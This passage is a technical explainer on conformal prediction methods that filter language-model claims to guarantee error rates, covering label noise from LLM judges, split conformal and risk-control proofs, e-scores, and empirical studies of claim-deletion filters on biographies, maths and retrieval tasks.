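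Under a 10% marginal guarantee, the chance that a particular response contains an error can be higher or lower than 10%. Some methods, such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), aim to control the error rate within each group of prompts, which requires enough labelled examples from every group.

### What counts as false

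The guarantee limits what the person or program labelling the calibration claims would count as errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof works for any consistent judge of whether a reference text implies a claim, including domain experts, crowd workers and automatic fact checkers. In their experiments, they checked claims using Google and counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false.

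The meaning of a guaranteed error rate can depend mostly on how unverifiable claims are counted. In the biographies that Rahali and colleagues tested, Wikipedia supported 41% of the claims, contradicted 5%, and had too little evidence to settle the other 54%. They counted all the unresolved claims as errors, so their guarantee mostly limits claims that Wikipedia doesn't confirm. When human annotators checked 198 claims the system kept, they found 164 supported, 11 contradicted and 23 unresolved. The error rate was 6% among the claims with a clear verdict, and 17% among all 198 if the unresolved ones count as errors.

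The choice of evidence has a similar effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. Many true facts about a person are missing from the article, and a checker that uses only the article gives them the same label as false ones.

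### From labelled errors to true errors

When the labels contain mistakes, a short argument links the guarantee to the true error rate. A filtered response that contains a false claim falls into one of two cases. Either the labeller marks at least one of its kept claims as false, or the labeller passes all of them. The guarantee limits responses with a claim marked false to a fraction α. If β is the probability that the labeller passes a kept response containing a false claim, then

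true response-level error ≤ α + β.

With a target of 10% and β = 6%, the true error rate is at most 16%. β is a fraction of all responses, including the correct ones. True claims that the labeller marks as false don't weaken the bound, but they make the threshold stricter, so the user loses some correct content.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the same argument for single answers. They needed an automatic way to decide whether a model's answer matched the reference answer, so they compared several methods with their own reading of 100 answers from a dataset with many long answers. Two measures based on shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. They then asked a language model to rate the similarity from 1 to 10, and chose a cut-off that left four mistakes. They concluded that the measured error rate would be, on average, at most 5 percentage points below the true one.

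An operator can estimate β by having people check a random sample of filtered responses. If they check 100 and find none in which the labeller missed a false claim, β is below 3% with 95% confidence. Checking individual claims is less informative, because the chance of a miss grows with the number of claims in a response. If 3% of the claims a labeller accepts are false, and these mistakes are independent, a response with ten accepted claims has a 26% chance of containing a false one.

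### How reliable model judges are

Language models now do most of this labelling, and in recent comparisons they agreed with people roughly 85% to 90% of the time. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels for claims from peer reviews matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found 86% agreement between GPT-5.4 and one annotator on 372 claims about images. The direction of the mistakes matters more for the guarantee than their number, and the studies differ in which direction the mistakes go.

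Rahali and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with human annotators on 200 biographical claims. The model agreed with the annotators on 85% of the claims but missed 9 of the 28 unsupported ones. The researchers infer that the labels used for their guarantee miss about a third of unsupported claims. That inference is shaky because the sample had only 28 unsupported claims and a different model, GPT-4o, had produced the calibration labels. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the automatic checker was instead too strict. On claims where the two annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, probably in part because it treats a failed search as evidence against a claim.

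A judge's leniency also depends on the subject. In the medical test by Huang and colleagues, an operator who counted only the claims GPT-5.4 refuted as false would miss most of the errors, and β could be large.

### Random mistakes and lenient judges

Several studies test a guarantee by flipping some of the calibration labels at random. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, flipping 10% of the labels on a set of science questions cut the answer rate from 0.849 to 0.085, and violations of the error limit fell from 0.11 to 0. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model that judges which of two answers is better. The true error rate stayed below the 10% target with up to 20% of the labels flipped, but at 20% many versions of the system gave almost no verdicts.

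Both papers describe this as a desirable way to fail. But it follows from the kind of mistake they tested. Suppose a labeller catches a fraction t of the wrong answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of the right ones. If the true error rate is e, the labelled error rate is

f + (t − f)e.

Flipping 10% of labels at random gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so the labelled rate is 0.1 + 0.8e. Even perfect answers appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so the system answers almost nothing. Experiments with random flips don't test the effect of a lenient judge, which makes the error rate look lower than it is. If the judge misses a third of the wrong answers and never flags a right one, the labelled rate is only two thirds of the true rate, and a system that appears to meet a 10% target may be wrong 15% of the time.

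### Correcting for a noisy judge

If t and f are known, the operator can correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate both from a small set of human-labelled answers, then apply the judge to a much larger set. They replace the target α with f + (t − f)α, the error rate expected from the judge's labels if the true rate were exactly α. They then lower this figure to allow for sampling error in both sets.

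That allowance can be large. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, people have labelled 200 answers and found 20 wrong, and the judge has labelled 10,000. The operator accepts at most a 5% risk of approving a model whose true error rate is 10% or more. With these numbers, the formula of Feng and colleagues gives roughly how low a model's true error rate must be for it to have an even chance of passing.

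| Evidence | True error rate needed | If t and f were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 6.5% | |
| With a judge that has t = 0.7 and f = 0.05 | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| With a judge that has t = 0.9 and f = 0.02 | 7.8% | 9.4% |

The operator would do better to ignore the weaker judge, even with its 10,000 extra labels, and use only the 200 human ones. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge helps only if its quality is above a certain level. In their experiments, uncertainty about t and f worsened the performance of every practical method they compared.

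Their test also concerns a fixed model's overall error rate. An operator setting a threshold needs to know how often the judge errs on the claims the system keeps. The judge may err more often on these than on claims in general, especially if the same model serves as both detector and judge. A false claim that the model treats as true will then get a high detector score and a label of "true".

Other methods reduce the number of wrong labels. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge searches the web when it is unsure, and if it is still unsure, it abstains and passes the case to a person. Thresholds set from human labels keep the error rate among its verdicts within a chosen limit, with probability 1 − δ. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence to choose which of the model's labels people check. Its limit on the remaining errors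 holds even if that confidence is badly calibrated. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) directs expert checks to the labels that would most distort a final score if wrong.

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people make mistakes. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims. When Rahali and colleagues reviewed the 37 claims on which GPT-5.1 and their annotators had disagreed, they corrected seven of the human labels.

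## How labelled examples produce a guarantee

Operators can turn labels they trust into a guarantee with split conformal prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and the split version dates from 2002. The method applies to predictions of any kind and is easiest to follow on a problem that doesn't involve claims or language models.

Suppose an app predicts how long bus journeys will take, and its passengers want a margin of error that holds at least 80% of the time. The operator takes ten past journeys that the app did not learn from and notes how far off each prediction was. In order of size, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 21 minutes. The margin is the k-th smallest error, with

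k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration examples, α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9, so the margin is 13 minutes. If the app predicts 40 minutes for the next journey, it tells passengers to expect between 27 and 53.

A margin set at the ninth error would hold for a new journey 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. The eighth error, 10 minutes, would hold only 8 times in 11, or 73% of the time, even though 80% of the past errors were no larger.

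### The rank argument

These figures depend on one assumption, that the ten old journeys and the new one are exchangeable. Their joint distribution must stay the same when their order is shuffled. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two common cases: independent draws from a single distribution, and draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Draws from the pool are not independent, since no journey can come up twice, but every order is equally likely. The assumption fails if the ten journeys took place in August and the new one takes place in a snowstorm.

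Suppose first that no two errors are equal. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest of all n + 1 errors, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The new error is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank among the n + 1 is k or less. Therefore

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest calibration error) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

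where the last step holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only raise this probability.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so if there are no ties, the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 examples and a 10% target, the margin holds between 90% and 90.1% of the time, so the method is only slightly more conservative than the target requires.

With very few examples, the formula can give a k larger than n. Eight examples and a 10% target give k = 9, but there is no ninth error to use. The only safe margin is then infinite, so a system that can abstain must withhold everything. A 10% target needs at least 9 examples, and a 1% target at least 99.

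### Why the model doesn't matter

The proof uses only the order of the errors, not how the app makes its predictions. A worse app has larger errors and so gets a wider margin, but its errors still fall within that margin 80% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the same is true of any score from any model. If the score is random noise, the guarantee still holds, but the output is useless. A classifier with such a score would list enough random labels to include the right one as often as promised.

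The operator must keep the calibration examples out of training. A model usually does better on examples it has learned from, so its errors on them would be smaller than its error on a new case. The training data can otherwise come from anywhere. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) that only the calibration examples and the new cases need to share a distribution. This suits language models, whose training data an operator often can't inspect. But the guarantee no longer applies if the model was trained on the calibration questions and not on the users' questions.

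### How many examples to label

The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over calibration sets, and the error rate varies from one set to another. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the examples are independent and no scores tie, the error rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. Each score can be replaced with the fraction of the population that scores lower. These new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so the k-th smallest of n such values has a known distribution, which gives the Beta result.

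The table applies this to a 10% target. The last column gives the average error rate an operator should aim for so that at least nine in ten calibration sets yield a true error rate of at most 10%.

| Calibration examples | Average error rate | Middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of a rate above 15% | Average to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.7% | 1.4% to 17.6% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 5.5% to 15.2% | 6% | 5.9% |
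| 1,000 | 10.0% | 8.5% to 11.6% | below 0.01% | 8.8% |

With 25 labelled examples, the average error rate is well below the target because k rounds up from 23.4 to 24, but one set of examples in eleven still gives an error rate above 15%. With 1,000 examples, the error rate is rarely more than two percentage points from the target. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

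The same theory explains the spread of about 9 percentage points that Mohri and Hashimoto measured. For 25 calibration and 25 test examples, a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives the measured error rate a standard deviation of 7 points for a 10% target and 11 points for a 20% target, so chance alone would produce a similar spread. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of the error rate over a finite batch of future cases, assuming only exchangeability.

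Other conformal methods can vary far more from one dataset to another. Full conformal prediction, which uses the same labelled examples for training and calibration, has the same average guarantee. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that makes full conformal prediction fail on every future case for nearly a fraction α of the possible datasets. The score is contrived, and the scores people use in practice may not have this problem.

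### Losses that come in degrees

So far each case has been a success or a failure, but a system that outlines polyps in medical images might miss 5% of a polyp or half of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to such losses. The loss must have a known maximum B, and it must never increase as the threshold rises. If Lᵢ(t) is the loss on calibration example i at threshold t, the operator chooses the lowest t for which

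(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The new example's loss is unknown, so the formula uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place. With 99 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a 10% target, the calibration losses can add up to at most 9.

The proof compares the operator with someone who also knows the new example's losses. This person picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α. That threshold would be the same whichever example was new. The new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is their average, which is at most α. The operator's threshold is at least as high, because B is at least as large as the loss it replaces. A higher threshold can't increase the loss, so the operator's expected loss is also at most α. The proof also requires the strictest threshold to keep the loss at or below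 α on every example, as it does when deleting everything counts as a loss of 0.

When every loss is 0 or 1, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. If the examples are independent and their losses rarely jump at the same threshold, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1). The polyp test used 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

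Smaller calibration sets leave more of the permitted loss unused. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate the unused part for each possible new example and distribute it among all n + 1 examples. Their rule is never stricter than the original. On an image classification task with 50 calibration examples and a 15% target, it raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average answer from 10.8 candidate labels to 8.9. With 1,000 examples, the lower bound above implies that at most about 0.2 percentage points can be recovered.

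The proof fails if the loss can rise with the threshold, as the false-claim share does when the system deletes true claims. The expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that some control is still possible if removing one example barely changes the result.

### Testing each threshold

The stronger guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, usually comes from statistical tests. These tests assume that the examples are independent.

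Bates and colleagues compute an upper confidence bound for each threshold, which is at least the true expected loss with probability 1 − δ. The simplest version adds the Hoeffding margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), to the measured loss. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which the bound is below α at that threshold and all higher ones.

As long as the loss never increases with the threshold, searching over many thresholds requires no extra margin. Suppose the true expected loss falls to α at a threshold t*. The expected loss can exceed α only if the operator chooses a threshold below t*. The rule allows that only if the bound at t* is less than α, the true loss there. The chance that this one bound is too low is at most δ.

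Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, remove the restriction on the loss. For each threshold they test the hypothesis that the expected loss is above α. The test produces a p-value, which limits how likely such a low measured loss would be if the hypothesis were true. For a measured loss R̂ below α, a simple choice is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

A threshold passes if its p-value is small enough. But testing many thresholds gives bad ones many chances to pass by luck. If an operator runs independent tests on 20 bad thresholds at the 10% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

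The Bonferroni correction accounts for testing many thresholds by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing instead uses the full δ for each test, but goes through the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to lax, and stops at the first failure. It approves a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

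Suppose an operator has 1,000 examples marked right or wrong and both α and δ are 10%. The highest measured error rate that passes depends on the correction and on how tight the p-value is.

| Correction | Simple p-value | Exact binomial p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Bonferroni with 100 thresholds | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Conformal risk control, which limits only the average error rate over calibration sets, would accept a measured rate of 9.9%. When outputs are scored only as right or wrong, most of the margin in the first column comes from a crude formula, and the exact calculation removes much of it without requiring more labels.

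Learn then Test produces a list of approved thresholds, and its guarantee covers all of them at once. The operator can therefore reuse the same data to choose the approved threshold that keeps the most claims. The method can also limit several error rates together, or tune several settings. If no threshold passes, the system has to abstain on everything.

### Choosing the target afterwards

All of these methods require the operator to fix α before seeing the new output. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, González and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily a user can break this rule. The user sets a target of 10%, and the system keeps the first two steps of a maths solution. The user then notices that a 1% target would have kept the same two steps, and concludes that the chance of an error is only 1%.

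An answer's p-score is the lowest target error rate at which the system would keep it. Suppose a model's answers are all wrong and the operator has 999 calibration prompts. By the rank argument, a new answer's p-score is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. A system with a fixed 10% target shows 10% of these wrong answers, as guaranteed. But a user who quotes each shown answer's p-score as its error rate will quote about 5% on average, and sometimes 0.1%.

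Size distortion is one measure of the damage. Each error counts as 1 divided by the error rate the user quoted, so an error at a quoted 1% counts as 100, and the size distortion is the average count per prompt. It is at most 1 when the target error rate is fixed and the guarantee holds. In the example, it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

The repair uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that a score keeps the size distortion at or below 1, however the user chooses α, exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value. Dhillon and colleagues build such a score for language models. For a new answer it is

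s = (f + f₁ + … + fₙ)/((n + 1) f),

where f is a number that rises with the answer's detector score, and fᵢ is the same number for the highest-scoring false answer to calibration prompt i, or 0 if there is none. The user keeps answers with s ≤ α and can choose α after seeing s.

For a prompt with a single false answer, the user's worst choice is to quote exactly that answer's score, s. The error then counts as 1/s, which is (n + 1) f divided by the sum of all n + 1 values. If each prompt in turn took the place of the new one, these counts would add up to n + 1, so their average is 1. Exchangeability makes every prompt equally likely to be the new one, so the expected count is at most 1. With several false answers, the same argument applies to the one with the highest detector score.

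Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts. For each of 50 prompts, the highest-scoring false answer has a detector score of 0.6, and the other 49 prompts have no false answers. Let f convert the score to odds, so that 0.9 becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three new answers then compare as follows.

| Detector score | p-score | e-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 1% | 33% |

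All three answers outrank every false calibration answer, so they get the same p-score, the lowest possible with 99 prompts. The e-score also depends on how far each one scores above the false answers, and the choice of f strongly affects it here. If f were the detector score itself, the best answer would get an e-score of 31%.

Dhillon and colleagues tested both scores on maths solutions by 12 open models, in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. When α depended on the scores, e-scores kept the size distortion at or below 1, while p-scores did so only when the system excluded everything. However, e-scores kept fewer correct solutions when α could not exceed 1. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the same freedom to fix the size of the output first and then derive the error level from it.

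A limit on size distortion is still weaker than most users would assume. It ensures that errors at a quoted rate of 1% occur on at most 1% of all prompts. If a user quotes 1% on only 2% of prompts, up to half of those answers could be wrong. Users would prefer a guarantee that at most 1% of the answers quoted at 1% are wrong, but *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), citing Koning, notes that this is generally impossible.

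## Deleting claims until everything left is true

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto extended split conformal prediction from single predictions to whole responses. Their method, conformal factuality, deletes the claims with the lowest detector scores so that the remaining claims are all true with a probability the operator chooses.

### Weaker text instead of wider margins

The bus app makes its prediction safer by widening it, since "between 27 and 53 minutes" fits more journeys than "40 minutes". A response has no margin to widen, but a system can make it less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto count a response as correct when a reference entails it. The reference can be an answer key, a Wikipedia page or everything a checker can find through Google. For a response y, let

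E(y) = the set of all texts that entail y.

A response y is correct exactly when the reference belongs to E(y), the set of texts that entail y. Far more possible biographies entail "Maria Holm was a chemist" than entail "Maria Holm was a Danish chemist who won a national science prize in 1951". Deleting a claim can only enlarge the set, just as widening a prediction interval can only include more values. Every text entails an empty response, so deleting enough claims always makes a response correct.

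This method gives the user a single response, rather than a set of candidate answers as some methods do, and it doesn't require listing the texts in E(y).

### The algorithm

The operator carries out the first five steps once and the last one for every new prompt.

1. Collect n prompts of the kind that users will send, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each response into claims and give each claim a detector score.
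3. Label each claim true or false against the reference.
4. Record the safe threshold of each response, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none.
5. Sort the safe thresholds and take the k-th smallest as the cut, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. If k is larger than n, delete everything.
6. Split and score each new response in the same way, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut, and merge the rest into prose.

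The rank argument works as before, with the safe threshold in place of the bus app's prediction error. If the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, the new response's safe threshold is at or below the cut with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, all the response's false claims also score at or below the cut, so the last step deletes them. The operator doesn't need to know the new response's safe threshold.

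Tied scores are a problem here too. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's detector scores counts how many of five further responses support a claim. This score has only a few possible values, so they break ties using the model's stated confidence.

### The merging assumption

Users read the merged text, so strictly speaking the operator should check that text at every possible threshold. Checking each claim once takes much less work. This is enough if merging adds nothing to the claims, so that the reference entails the merged text exactly when it entails every claim in that text.

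Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for merging and told it not to add information or reasoning, but it did not always follow this instruction. One of their maths problems is to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, and the original answer got the middle term wrong. The filter deleted that step. The merged answer then ended with i + i⁻²⁵ + i, a line that does not appear in the original. The line is correct, but GPT-4 worked it out while merging, so no detector had scored it.

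A merged text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Another problem asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy two inequalities. GPT-4 wrongly gave these integers as −7 and 7. The filter deleted that claim but kept the statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. A reader would naturally take 0 as the answer, but the correct answer is −15.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has labelled 19 biographies and found these safe thresholds:

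0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.35, 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63, 0.75, 0.82, 0.93.

The five claims about Maria Holm scored 0.97 (chemist), 0.91 (Danish), 0.84 (Copenhagen), 0.66 (first paper in 1938) and 0.40 (prize in 1951).

| Target error rate | k | Cut | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0.63 | chemist, Danish, Copenhagen, 1938 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.82 | chemist, Danish, Copenhagen |
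| 5% | 19 | 0.93 | chemist |
| Below 5% | 20 | none | none |

At the 20% target, the system already deletes the false claim about the prize, so the only further claims it deletes from Holm's biography at stricter targets are true. For targets below 5%, 19 labelled biographies are too few to guarantee the error rate, so the system must delete every claim.

Sixteen of the 19 calibration biographies contain a false claim, so about 84% of responses would have an error without a filter. Filtering with a 20% target lowers that to at most 20% on average. A better model would lose fewer claims under the same target. If 16 of the 19 biographies had been free of errors, the cutoff for the 20% target would have been 0, and every claim with a positive score would have stayed.

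### The original experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and making the labels by hand. They compared several detector scores, including random numbers, the claim's position in the response, GPT-4's stated confidence and the number of supporting responses. The number of supporting responses did especially well and gave roughly these results.

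| Prompts | Correct responses before filtering | Correct responses after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

At the 20% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the deletions were not confined to the hard ones. Some lost far more. A paragraph about the architect Zelma Wilson was cut to the statement that she was an American architect, and for one athlete the system replied only that it was uncertain. Replacing each score with the claim's rank within its response spread the losses more evenly but deleted more claims overall.

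These results come from 50 prompts per dataset and a model that is now several generations old, so they mainly show that the method could work. They don't show how much of an answer a current system would keep.

### Answers that still answer the question

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues tested conformal factuality on systems that retrieve documents before they answer, as many current systems do. They used 601 biographies and about 1,000 prompts each from the maths and Google datasets. They gave the answering model a text with the information it needed, so that search failures would not affect the results. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, labelled the claims. On 200 sampled claims, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time.

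A filtered response can contain several true claims and still be useless. If a user asks when Maria Holm won her prize, "Maria Holm was Danish" doesn't help. Chen and colleagues therefore call a response sufficient if it has enough correct information to answer the question. They report the share of all filtered responses that are sufficient, and the share of originally sufficient responses that remain so after filtering. If 80 of 100 original responses answer the question and 40 still do after filtering, these figures are 40% and 50%.

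The two figures differed most on the maths problems and the Google questions. Some of the apparent damage there came from the answering model, which had left out necessary information before the filter deleted anything. But the filter also did a lot of damage. At strict targets, it kept only a small share of the true claims with every detector score that Chen and colleagues tried, and it left many responses empty.

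### Small and large scorers

Chen and colleagues also looked for the detector scores that keep the most true claims at a given target. When a language model did the scoring, showing it the retrieved text and averaging several scores for the same claim both helped consistently. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, which produces many ties. Asking the model to reason first or to highlight evidence did not reliably help.

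Larger scorers were not reliably better. Larger Llama models kept more true claims, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes beat much larger versions. OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model had no consistent advantage over its 20-billion-parameter one.

On biographies, an entailment model, which is trained only to judge whether one text implies another, matched or beat the language models with just 184 million parameters. On maths problems the result was partly reversed, and the language models kept more true claims and left fewer responses empty. This makes sense because a passage may include a person's birthplace but rarely includes the intermediate steps of a particular calculation.

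Chen and colleagues put the saving in computation at more than 100-fold. Their estimates imply a saving of about 29-fold over a single call to the 20-billion-parameter model, and nearly 150-fold if the system averages five calls. Either saving is a good reason to try a small entailment model first when claims can be checked directly against a text.

### Questions that need several searches

Some questions need more than one search because the system must find one fact before it can search for the next. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that make up to three searches. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets: the Google questions, a trivia set, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini generated the answers. For each dataset and model, they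 randomly split the questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

Without filtering, 56–76% of responses contained no unsupported claims. Filtering with a 5% target error rate raised this to 96–97%, meeting the target. But only 10–51% of responses kept any claims, and the systems kept 4–31% of their claims overall.

With GPT-4o mini, the same filter can behave differently on two of the datasets. "Error-free" here means that the checker found support for every kept claim.

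| Target error rate | Google questions: non-empty | Error-free among these | Trivia: non-empty | Error-free among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 10% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

On trivia, a stricter target left fewer answers, but those were more reliable. On the Google questions, tightening the target from 20% to 5% removed most of the answers and barely changed the reliability of the rest, so the system met its target almost entirely by returning empty answers. The 72% is rough because, on average, only about three of the 30 test answers were non-empty.

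The detector score is a likely cause. For each retrieved passage, it multiplies the passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then takes the highest product. This similarity mostly reflects the topic, so a claim with the wrong date can resemble the relevant passage almost as closely as a claim with the right one.

In October the same researchers tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and let it decide after each search whether to search again (Rehman and Yeh, 2026, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*). They kept the three datasets and nearly the same score.

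| Questions | Error-free without filtering | Non-empty at 10% target | Error-free among these | Non-empty at 5% target | Error-free among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Google | 65% | 51% | 85% | 17% | 89% |
| Trivia | 85% | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

At a target error rate of 20%, the filter deleted only 2% of the claims in the trivia answers, because 85% of those answers were already free of errors. With a stricter target, the system raised the share of error-free answers to 96%, but it had to leave about half of the questions unanswered.

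Llama 3.1 8B kept slightly more non-empty answers than GPT-6 Luna at the 5% target on all three datasets. This doesn't show that Llama is better for this purpose, because each model labelled its own claims and a weaker model may judge more leniently. These percentages also come from 60 questions per dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

### One confident false claim

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that the method uses only the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration response. If the detector mistakenly gives one false claim a high score, that response can end up with a very high safe threshold. If this happens often, the cut rises for all answers and the method deletes more true claims.

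In their tests, with 1,500 calibration responses and a target error rate of 20%, the method kept 6% of the claims in medical answers and 2% of those in biographies. At a 10% target, it kept 2% and 1%. Mohri and Hashimoto had kept about half the claims in GPT-4's biographies at the 20% target. Some of the difference is probably because GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and its biographies averaged 27 claims, so the detector had many chances to make a bad mistake in each one.

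In the worked example, the cut of 0.93 at the 5% target comes from a single false claim in one biography. If that claim had scored 0.83, the cut would have been 0.83, and Holm's biography would have kept three claims instead of one. At the 20% target the same change makes no difference, because the rule already allows three of the 19 safe thresholds to lie above the cut. A larger calibration set also reduces the effect of a single claim, because it allows more safe thresholds above the cut. At a 5% target, the 30 calibration questions that Rehman and Yeh used allow none, so the cut is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the whole set, while 300 questions would allow 14.

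More calibration data doesn't fully answer the objection, since Noh and colleagues had plenty. A common reply is that the detector score is at fault. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out that a filter with a perfect score would delete only false claims, but real scores are only weakly related to the truth. When they learned a better score by combining four existing ones, the share of claims kept in medical answers rose from 24% to 39% at a 10% target. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) adds that the result depends on how many false claims the model makes.

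Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with the same spread. If a response has one false claim, on average 10% of its true claims score below it. If the response has five false claims with independent scores, about 29% of its true claims score below the highest-scoring false one. Even an operator who knew each response's safe threshold would have to delete those true claims to remove every false one.

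Noh and colleagues themselves prove that better scores help, at least for a fixed threshold. They compare an estimated score with the exact probability that each claim is true. The two lead to different decisions about a claim only if its exact probability lies within some distance ε of the threshold, or if the estimate is off by more than ε. The difference Δ between the shares of claims kept is therefore limited by

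Δ ≤ (mean squared error of the scores)/ε² + Cεᵝ,

where C and β describe how few claims have probabilities near the threshold. With β = 1 and the best choice of ε, the limit shrinks with the cube root of the squared error, so halving it takes an eightfold reduction. Better scores bring the filter closer to what exact probabilities would allow, but progress may be slow.

The reply is right that some failures come from the score. If false claims get some of the highest scores, as they seem to have done for GPT-4o mini on the Google questions, no rule that relies on those scores can remove them without deleting nearly everything else.

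A large part of the loss comes from applying a single cut to every response, as well as from the score. Noh and colleagues also compared two deletion rules on medical answers, using the same detector score, based on agreement between samples. At a 10% target, the original rule kept between 1% and 3% of claims, depending on the group of questions. Their own rule, which multiplies the scores of the claims it keeps and sets a separate cut for each group, kept between 36% and 49% with a similar error rate. In the worked example, three of the 19 biographies contain no false claims, but at the 20% target they would lose every claim that scores 0.63 or less.

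## Keeping more true claims and holding the rate for each kind of question

A filter that uses a single cut for all responses can meet its target error rate on average but exceed it on the hardest questions. Noh and colleagues ran the original filter on biographies with a 20% target. Overall, 19% of the filtered responses contained a false claim, but the figure was 26% for people whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views and 15% for those with the most. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap in text written by Google's Gemma 3 12B. With the same target, 35% of the model's filtered responses about artworks contained a false claim, compared with 12% of those about films.

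The filter also needlessly deleted true claims about films, because their cutoff was stricter than a 20% target requires. Separate cutoffs for each kind of question would be stricter for artworks and more lenient for films.

### Why no guarantee can cover every prompt

Ideally, the limit would hold for each prompt x separately:

P(every kept claim is true | the prompt is x) ≥ 1 − α.

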